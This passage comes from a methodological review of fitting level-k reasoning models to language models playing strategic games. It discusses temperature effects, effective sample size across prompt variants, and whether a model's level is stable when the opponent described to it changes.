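The main experiment tested all 360 combinations of six sizes of Qwen 2.5, five temperatures from 0.2 to 1.3, two degrees of quantisation (how coarsely the software stores the weights), versions with and without instruction tuning, and neutral, cooperative or competitive wording. In each combination, groups of four copies of the model played a public goods game. Every round, each player received 20 tokens and decided how many to put in a shared pot, and every token in the pot gave each player 0.4 tokens.

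Higher temperatures and larger models both widened the spread of first-round contributions. Instruction tuning raised first-round contributions, while quantisation had no measurable effect on average. No combination reproduced the distribution of human contributions.

These results provide little information about levels. A token in the pot returns only 0.4 to the player who contributed it, so in a single round the best contribution is zero whatever the others do. A player at any level above 0 would therefore contribute nothing, so differences among those levels cannot explain a spread of contributions between 0 and 20.

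The claim that each model has one level rests instead on Teo's beauty contest, where the evidence is weak. Teo did not fit a mixture to the guesses, and describes each size of model as concentrating at "one or two points". The claim also cannot hold in general. If a model's scores strongly favour 33 and weakly favour 22, raising the temperature makes 22 more common and reveals a mixture that did not show at a low temperature.

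Two of the models made guesses that fit neither a single level nor noise around it. The largest guessed 44.44 at every temperature, with almost no variation. No level predicts that number from an anchor of 50, but it is the second cut-off for a player who rules out bad guesses from the top. The 3-billion-parameter model guessed about 0.9 on average, close to the equilibrium, when its weights were stored in four bits. Storing them in eight bits raised its average guess to about 44.5, which is closer to the level-0 anchor than to level 1.

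When Teo pooled answers from different model settings, their relative dispersion rose from 0.109 to 0.179, close to the human value of 0.200. Pooling can therefore produce a spread about as wide as the human one even if no single setting does. These results come from one author's tests of one older model family, so they may not apply to current models.

### Why findings on temperature differ

The four studies seem to disagree about whether temperature matters.

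| Study | Temperatures | Form of answer | What it measured | Effect of temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foster | 0.25 to 1.5 | One letter | Variation in answers to the same prompt | Clear increase |
| Teo | 0.2 to 1.3 | Number on the last line | Spread of first contributions | Small increase |
| Gao and colleagues | 0.5 and 1 | Number and reason | Distribution of requests | About the same |
| Kader and Lee | 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 | Free text with a final number | Fitted level | Little |

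Part of the disagreement comes from what the studies measured. Kader and Lee's level-k estimator has a separate parameter for the size of errors. If a higher temperature scatters guesses more widely around 22, that parameter can grow while the share of level-2 players stays the same. Quantal response has no separate error parameter, because λ itself describes the scatter. The same answers can therefore show little effect on level and a large effect on precision.

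Whether the λ/T rule applies also depends on the form of the answer. Kader and Lee let the models write freely before giving a final number in square brackets, so the rule does not apply to those answers. Their range of temperatures was narrow too.

Temperature also has little effect on a model that strongly favours one answer. If the odds in favour of that answer are 1,000 to 1 at a temperature of 1, they are still 100 to 1 at 1.5. Several of the models that Gao and colleagues tested gave a single number more than 98 percent of the time, so doubling the temperature may have had little visible effect on them.

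Foster's results show this contrast between models under the same conditions. Foster varied the temperature only for the three downloadable models, with the models answering immediately. On average, Qwen3.8 gave the less common action for a prompt in 9 percent of its replies at a temperature of 0.25 and 31 percent at 1.25. Gemma 4's average rose only from 1.5 percent at 0.25 to 6.9 percent at 1.5.

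Even for Qwen3.8, the λ/T rule fails once the prompts are pooled. At k = 8, the model's share of Top fell from 77 to 65 percent when the temperature rose fivefold. Top earns three base prizes more than Bottom against a random opponent, so these shares imply precisions of 0.40 and 0.21 per base prize. Precision therefore fell by about half, whereas the rule predicts a fall to a fifth. At the low temperature, more than half of the prompts produced the same answer nearly every time, Top for some and Bottom for others. The pooled share therefore mostly reflects how many prompts favour each action, and temperature does not change which action a prompt favours.

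### How much 100 answers are worth

A researcher who wants to know how a model plays a game, rather than how it responds to one wording, should collect answers from many variants of the prompt. The variants should swap the order and labels of the actions and change the phrasing. Rephrasing drastically changed one model's play in the bluffing game described earlier. Fitting the level separately for each variant shows whether the estimate stays the same.

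Answers to the same variant resemble each other, so they carry less information than the same number of independent answers. Suppose there are n answers, with m for each variant, and any two answers to the same variant have a correlation of ρ. Compared with independent answers, the variance of their average is larger by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. The effective sample size is therefore

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

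Suppose a model gives 10 answers to each of 10 prompt variants, and answers to the same variant have a correlation of 0.5. The effective sample size is then 100 / (1 + 9 × 0.5), or about 18, instead of 100. If half of the answers are 22, the usual 95 percent interval for that share, which treats the answers as independent, runs from 40 to 60 percent. Adjusting for the correlation widens it to about 27 to 73 percent.

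Collecting more answers to the same 10 variants barely helps. A thousand answers would be worth 19.8 independent ones, and no number of answers would be worth more than 20. Spreading 100 answers over 50 variants would make them worth 67. At the same correlation, 100 or even 1,000 answers to a single wording are worth about two. Kader and Lee's intervals for τ show how much τ would vary if they asked the same question again, but not if they changed the wording.

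A correlation of 0.5 is realistic for some games. When Qwen3.8 answered immediately as Row at k = 2, two replies to the same prompt matched 77 percent of the time. They would have matched half the time if the prompt variant made no difference, which implies a correlation of 0.54. At k = 4, where the payoffs gave the model more reason to choose Top, the same calculation gives only about 0.12. The formula treats the variants as a random selection of possible wordings. Balancing known influences such as listing order works better than random selection, because their effects largely cancel out in the average.

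Standard errors should reflect this grouping. Foster clusters them by variant, which allows all the answers to one variant to deviate together. With only 12 variants, the usual formula for clustered errors can make them too small, so Foster also uses a bootstrap that repeatedly reweights each variant's deviations as a block. Each answer should also come from a new conversation. When Foster asked for an even split and showed the models their earlier choices, five of the six models switched letters 80 to 99 percent of the time, and all 48 of Gemma 4's ten-choice sequences contained exactly five of each letter.

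Researchers should also report how many replies were invalid and why. Higher temperatures make unusable text more likely, so Foster dropped any temperature at which fewer than 95 percent of the first replies were valid. The plan included temperatures up to 2, but none of the three models met the threshold at 2. Gemma 4 came closest, with 87 percent valid replies in the game.

Discarding even a few invalid replies can bias the estimated level, because they may not be a random sample. Qwen3.8 hit the 16,384-token limit in 285 of 3,024 reasoned replies, nearly all of them at k = 4 and k = 8. If the longest chains of reasoning take the most steps, leaving them out lowers the fitted level in exactly the games where levels make different predictions. Replacing the missing replies with a default action, as the parser did in the bluffing game, would be worse. After Foster doubled the limit and reran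 the games, only 7 of 8,648 replies were cut off.

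## When is a level meaningful for a player with no fixed opponent model?

A language model's answers can also vary because it assumes a different opponent each time it answers. Level models don't account for this, because they give each player one fixed belief about the others. That assumption is probably right for a person who plays one beauty contest, but a language model that answers the same prompt 100 times starts afresh each time. If the prompt mentions only "another participant", the model may describe a careless guesser in one chain of thought and a game theorist in the next.

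### One player who looks like three

Let q(o) be the probability that the model imagines opponent o in a given run, and P(a | o) the probability that it then chooses action a. The overall probability of the action is

P(a) = Σ_o q(o) · P(a | o).

A language model might always give the best response to its opponent model in the two-thirds beauty contest with a large group, while that opponent model varies between runs. It guesses 33 in the 30 percent of runs where its opponent model is random guessing, 22 in the 50 percent where it is level-1 play, and 0 in the 20 percent where it is equilibrium play. A group of people with 30 percent at level 1, 50 percent at level 2 and 20 percent playing the equilibrium would produce the same guesses in the same shares. The likelihood depends only on the guesses, so a level-k fit gives the same three types in both cases.

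A new wording could change the fit without changing how well the model responds to any given opponent. If the wording led the model to imagine random guessers in 60 percent of runs, level-1 players in 30 percent and equilibrium players in 10 percent, the model would seem to reason less deeply than before.

The average guess doesn't show whether a player is switching between opponents. A player who expects a group with all three types, in the original shares, expects an average of 31.7 and guesses 21.1 every time. The model that switches between opponents also averages 21.1, although it never guesses that number.

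Describing the opponents in the prompt separates these cases. If the prompt says that the others guess at random, the perfect best-responder guesses 33 in every run, while people whose levels are fixed habits still guess 33, 22 and 0. The last column of the table adds players who adapt to their opponents as far as their capacity allows, as in Alaoui and Penta's theory. Of these players, 30 percent can take one step of reasoning, 50 percent can take two, and 20 percent can take any number. They expect strong opponents unless the prompt says otherwise.

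| What the prompt says about the others | Perfect best-responder | Fixed levels | Limited capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 33, 22, 0 | 33, 22, 0 | 33, 22, 0 |
| They guess at random | 33 | 33, 22, 0 | 33 |
| They respond to random guesses | 22 | 33, 22, 0 | 33, 22 |
| They are perfectly rational and expect others to be | 0 | 33, 22, 0 | 33, 22, 0 |

An experiment needs a weak opponent to expose fixed levels and a strong one to expose limited capacity. The description of the opponent must also be specific. Given only "a human", a player could picture a schoolchild in one run and an economist in the next, so even a perfect best-responder's level would vary between runs.

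### What the prompts said

The prompts in two of the main studies did not fully specify the opponent. In most of their games, Jia and colleagues told the model that a "player two" would pick a column. They also told it which of the two numbers in each cell was its own, and to maximise that number. They did not say that the other number was player two's payoff, or that player two was trying to maximise anything. Most models probably infer both from convention. A model that didn't would lack the opponent's payoffs and could not get past level 1, however well it reasoned.

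Liu and colleagues gave both players' payoffs but called the other player only "your opponent". Their prompt also described a repeated game of 30 rounds, whereas level models describe games played once. If a language model responds as though its opponent will remember its moves, it may cooperate for reasons that no level accounts for.

This matters for one of their main claims, that the models do not significantly change their strategies when they face different players and that the benchmark is therefore robust. They estimated each model's mean level against each opponent and based the claim on the variance of these means, which stayed below 0.1 in every condition with four levels allowed.

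In the basic condition, however, a model received the same prompt whether it faced GPT-4o or Llama 3.1, so it could not treat them differently. The low variance shows that repeating the prompt gives a similar estimate, but it is not evidence of how a model treats different opponents.

The threshold of 0.1 is also loose. In the basic level-k results, the variance between the six models' mean levels is about 0.04, so a benchmark could meet the threshold and still be too noisy to rank them. The actual variance within each model was much lower, from 0.006 to 0.012, but with five levels allowed it reached 0.18 for GPT-4o and 0.23 for DeepSeek-V3. The prompts were still the same for every opponent, so this variation must come from chance or the fitting.

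The memory condition is more informative because the model could see how its opponent had played. Under level-k, memory raised the variance for five of the six models, and DeepSeek-V3's rose from 0.008 to 0.075. Adaptation to the opponent could explain these increases, though DeepSeek-V3's variance rose even more, to 0.087, when it talked to an adviser and learned nothing about the opponent. In the Poisson version, memory raised the variance for only three models.

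A good player should act at a higher level against a level-3 opponent than against a random one, so it is odd to want a consistent level across opponents. If a model knew which opponent it faced and its level still didn't change, that would suggest it was playing from habit.

### One model across 13 games

Jia and colleagues' estimates of τ vary widely from game to game. For o1-preview, τ ranges from 0.069 in a prisoner's dilemma with a harsher punishment for defection to 4.741 in the standard zero-sum game. Rankings also reverse between games. o1-preview is far above DeepSeek-R1 in that zero-sum game (4.74 against 0.08) but far below it in the stag hunt with a high reward for cooperation (0.63 against 4.23).

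Some of this variation might reflect real differences between games. A prisoner's dilemma could suggest a cooperative partner, while a zero-sum game could suggest an adversary. The three versions of the zero-sum game are a stricter test because they differ mainly in the size of the payoffs. Under level-k, each level above 0 chooses the same action in all three versions. The second parameter, γ, can adjust for the difference in payoff size, so a stable player should have a similar τ in each.

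| Model | Low stakes | Standard | High stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 3.13 | 4.74 | 4.31 |
| GPT-4o | 0.73 | 1.54 | 1.94 |
| QwQ 32B | 3.89 | 3.60 | 1.44 |
| Granite 3.1 8B | 3.43 | 1.43 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.23 | 0.08 | 1.20 |

Only o1-preview's τ stays high throughout. As the stakes rise, τ falls for QwQ and Granite, with Granite going from more than three steps of reasoning to none. If higher stakes made further reasoning worthwhile, as Alaoui and Penta argue they do for people, τ should rise instead. Noise could again explain some of the decline.

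Some of the extreme τ values correspond to less extreme choices. The formula that links τ to choice shares in two-action games gives 0.069 for a player who picks the better action in 16 of 30 runs. This suggests that o1-preview split its choices almost evenly in the harsher prisoner's dilemma. It might have chosen at random, or it might have imagined a cooperative partner in about half of its runs and reasoned carefully in every run.

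### Do people keep their level?

It would be unfair to expect a language model's level to be more stable than a person's. In *On the Persistence of Strategic Sophistication*, Georganas, Healy and Weber (2014) define several kinds of stability. They treat a player's level as a function k(g, s), where g is the game and s is what the player knows about the opponent. If k can be any function, knowing that someone acted at level 2 in one game doesn't help predict their level in the next, so the theory makes predictions about individuals only if k is restricted. The strictest restriction is that a player's level is the same everywhere. A looser one lets the level change with information about the opponent but not with the game. An even looser one requires only a stable ranking of players, so that if Ann is above Bob in one game, she is not below him in another.

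They tested these rules on 116 students at Ohio State University, who played four "undercutting" games and six two-player guessing games of the type that Kader and Lee later gave to language models. In one undercutting game, each player picks a number from 1 to 7. A player wins $10 from the opponent by choosing 4 when the opponent chooses 5, 6 or 7, or by going exactly one below an opponent who chooses 4 or less. Level 1, which best responds to random play, chooses 4, level 2 chooses 3, level 3 chooses 2, and all higher levels choose 1, the equilibrium.

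The table compares how often a student had the same level in two games, or in the two families of games, with how often this would happen if the levels were drawn independently.

| Comparison | Same level (%) | Expected by chance (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Two undercutting games | 57.6 | 26.3 |
| Two guessing games | 34.7 | 31.1 |
| Undercutting family and guessing family | 27.3 | 29.4 |

Students' levels were fairly stable across the undercutting games, which closely resemble each other, but did not carry over to the guessing games at all. The students' ranking did not carry over either. Among pairs of students, the one with the higher level in the undercutting games had the lower level in the guessing games in 25.0 percent of cases and the higher level in only 22.7 percent.

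Every student played each game against three opponents: a random student, the student with the highest total score on a set of quizzes, and the student with the lowest. In the undercutting games, students played at higher levels against the top scorer than against the bottom scorer. In the guessing games, the opponent made no significant difference. Neither a student's quiz scores nor their level in the undercutting games helped much in predicting whether they would adjust to the opponent.

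Georganas and colleagues suspect that level-k reasoning is one of several methods, and that only some games and instructions trigger it. In their experiment, 14.2 percent of guesses exactly matched a level's prediction, compared with 48.9 percent in Costa-Gomes and Crawford's original experiment with these guessing games. Costa-Gomes and Crawford had given longer instructions and made people pass a test on best responses. In an earlier draft, Georganas and colleagues report that they gave one guessing game a dominant strategy, a choice that is best whatever the opponent does, and very few students chose it. Many of the students' guesses were evidently not best responses to any belief. A prompt that explains best responses to a language model, or works through one, may therefore create the levels that the researcher then measures.

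Other evidence suggests that people's levels are a little more stable. Stahl and Wilson counted 35 of 48 players as stable, but a player needed only a 15 percent probability of being the same type in the later games. Colin Camerer told Georganas and colleagues that in a set of 22 matrix games, people's average level in the first half explained 37 percent of the variation in the second. But in the experiment by Chen and colleagues described earlier, students' levels in two kinds of game matched barely more often than chance, even when the experiment controlled their beliefs. People's levels seem to persist between similar games but hardly at all between different kinds of game.

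### A level given as an instruction

A level might also be useful as an instruction to a language model, however the model plays without one. Manning and Horton (2026), in *General Social Agents*, used GPT-4o to predict how people play. Without instructions, GPT-4o chose 19 in 87 percent of 1,000 runs of the 11–20 game. They then wrote ten prompts, most of which assigned a range of levels, such as "You vary between a 1, 2, and 3-level thinker". They weighted the prompts so that the combined choices matched those of Arad and Rubinstein's students. The prompt for levels 1 to 3 received 47 percent of the weight, and the one for levels 0 to 5 received 34 percent.

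For comparison, they wrote prompts that each told the model always to ask for one particular number. Mixed in the right proportions, these prompts reproduced the students' requests perfectly, because the proportions could be set to match the observed frequencies. Arad and Rubinstein had also given two variants of the game to other students. On these, the mixture of levels cut the prediction error by 84 percent and 71 percent relative to GPT-4o without instructions. The fixed-number prompts did worse than uninstructed GPT-4o on both variants.

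Levels cannot fully explain this result, even though it appears to favor them over frequencies. In one variant, a player who asks for 20 also wins the bonus if the other asks for 11. With an anchor of 20, every level from 0 to 9 makes the same request as before, so a formal level-k model fitted to the original game would predict no change. But the share of students asking for 19 rose from 12 percent in the original to 47 percent, so the formal model would have made the same mistake as the fixed-number prompts. GPT-4o must have used something beyond the levels, perhaps which numbers the new rule makes attractive.

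Manning and Horton next defined a family of 883,320 games by varying the range of numbers, the size of the bonus and the rule for winning it, among other features. They drew 1,500 at random and collected choices from 4,249 people. The table shows, as a geometric average, how much more probability the level prompts assigned to people's choices than each rival did.

| Rival | Advantage of the level prompts |
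|---|---|
| GPT-4o without instructions | 1.54 times |
| Cognitive hierarchy with τ at 1.5 | 1.48 times |
| Equilibrium | 1.38 times |
| Every choice equally likely | 1.22 times |

The second and fourth rows together imply that the cognitive hierarchy, at the value Camerer and colleagues recommend, predicted worse than treating every choice as equally likely. GPT-4o without instructions also did worse than this even spread, because it tended to concentrate on too few numbers. On a logarithmic scale, an even spread would have achieved about half of the level prompts' advantage over uninstructed GPT-4o. The level prompts also had GPT-4o think through the game before choosing, which the uninstructed version apparently did not do, so the design does not isolate the effect of the levels.

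All of these predictions are about people. They do not show that GPT-4o has a level of its own, since it played as a level-0 or a level-3 thinker when asked. If one sentence in the prompt can set the level, the level estimated from answers given without it is only a default, which may be easy to change.

### What a meaningful level would require

A level describes a language model, and not just one batch of its answers, only if the prompt states who the opponent is and how the opponent thinks. This fixes q(o), so any remaining spread must come from how the model responds. The game must also give each level its own action, or we can't infer the model's response from its choice.

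The most informative check is to change the opponent and see whether the model's answer changes by the right amount. Suppose the prompt for the 11–20 game describes opponents of level 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 in turn. A model that can take any number of steps should choose 19, 18, 17, 16 and 15. One that can take only three should choose 19, 18, 17, 17 and 17, and one that always plays at level 2 should choose 18 every time. The point where the answers stop changing is a much better candidate for "the model's level" than a τ fitted to games against an unspecified opponent. The prompt should describe how the opponents reason without stating their requests, because if it states them, the model needs only one step to respond.

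Zhang and Sarkar's experiment with described opponents is close to this design, and three of their four models were usually right. This suggests a minimum depth for those models but does not show their maximum.

The pattern should also hold when the wording, labels and order change but the payoffs and the opponent stay the same. If the limit is three steps under one description and six under another, the researcher has measured an effect of the descriptions rather than the model's level.

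Finally, a level estimated in some games should predict choices in others, and do so better than a simple rival. In the bluffing game described earlier, quantal response failed a weaker version of this test, on new rounds of the same game. Manning and Horton's sampling method would make a stronger one. A researcher defines a family of games in advance, draws n of them at random, has the language model play each one, and computes

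D = (1/n) Σ_g [ln P_level(a_g) − ln P_rival(a_g)],

where a_g is the model's choice in game g. A positive D favours the level. Because the games are a random sample, the usual confidence interval for D applies to the whole family, including games that nobody has played. Extra answers to the same game help much less than extra games do. The rival could be a rule such as "choose the action with the largest payoff", which needs no view of the opponent.

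A level can meet these requirements without being the same in every game. Georganas and colleagues likewise allow people's levels to change, as long as something predicts the change. A model that takes six steps in simple games and two in complicated ones could have a meaningful level if the researcher can say beforehand which games are simple and which are complicated.

### The case for a local level

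Many uses of a fitted level don't depend on whether the player has a fixed opponent model. A company that runs the same model with the same prompt against the same kind of rival wants to predict what the model will do in that setting. Suppose that in the 11–20 game, the model asks for 19 in 30 percent of runs, 18 in 50 percent and 17 in 20 percent. An opponent does best by asking for 17, which earns 27 on average, whether the model imagines three different opponents or stops reasoning at three different points.

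A table of choice frequencies would lead to the same advice, so a level is useful only if it adds something else. One use is predicting choices after a small change to the payoffs. If a model usually guesses 22 in the beauty contest and the target falls from two-thirds of the average to one-half, the frequencies suggest another 22, while level 2 predicts 12.5. Levels can also help when data are scarce, because 20 answers leave most of the 101 possible guesses with a frequency of zero, and a fitted level model assigns them sensible probabilities. People's levels persisted across similar undercutting games, which suggests that levels can predict people's choices after small changes to a game.

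This is a good argument for fitting levels, but it does not support most of the claims researchers make with them. A local level cannot rank two models if they imagine different opponents. It can also fail when someone edits the prompt. Suppose the company adds a line saying that the rival always asks for 20. If the spread of requests came from imagined opponents, the model will now ask for 19 every time, and its opponent should switch from 17 to 18 and earn 38. If the spread came from fixed habits, the requests will not change and 17 is still the best reply. The original fit gives the same levels in both cases, so the company cannot use it to predict which will happen.
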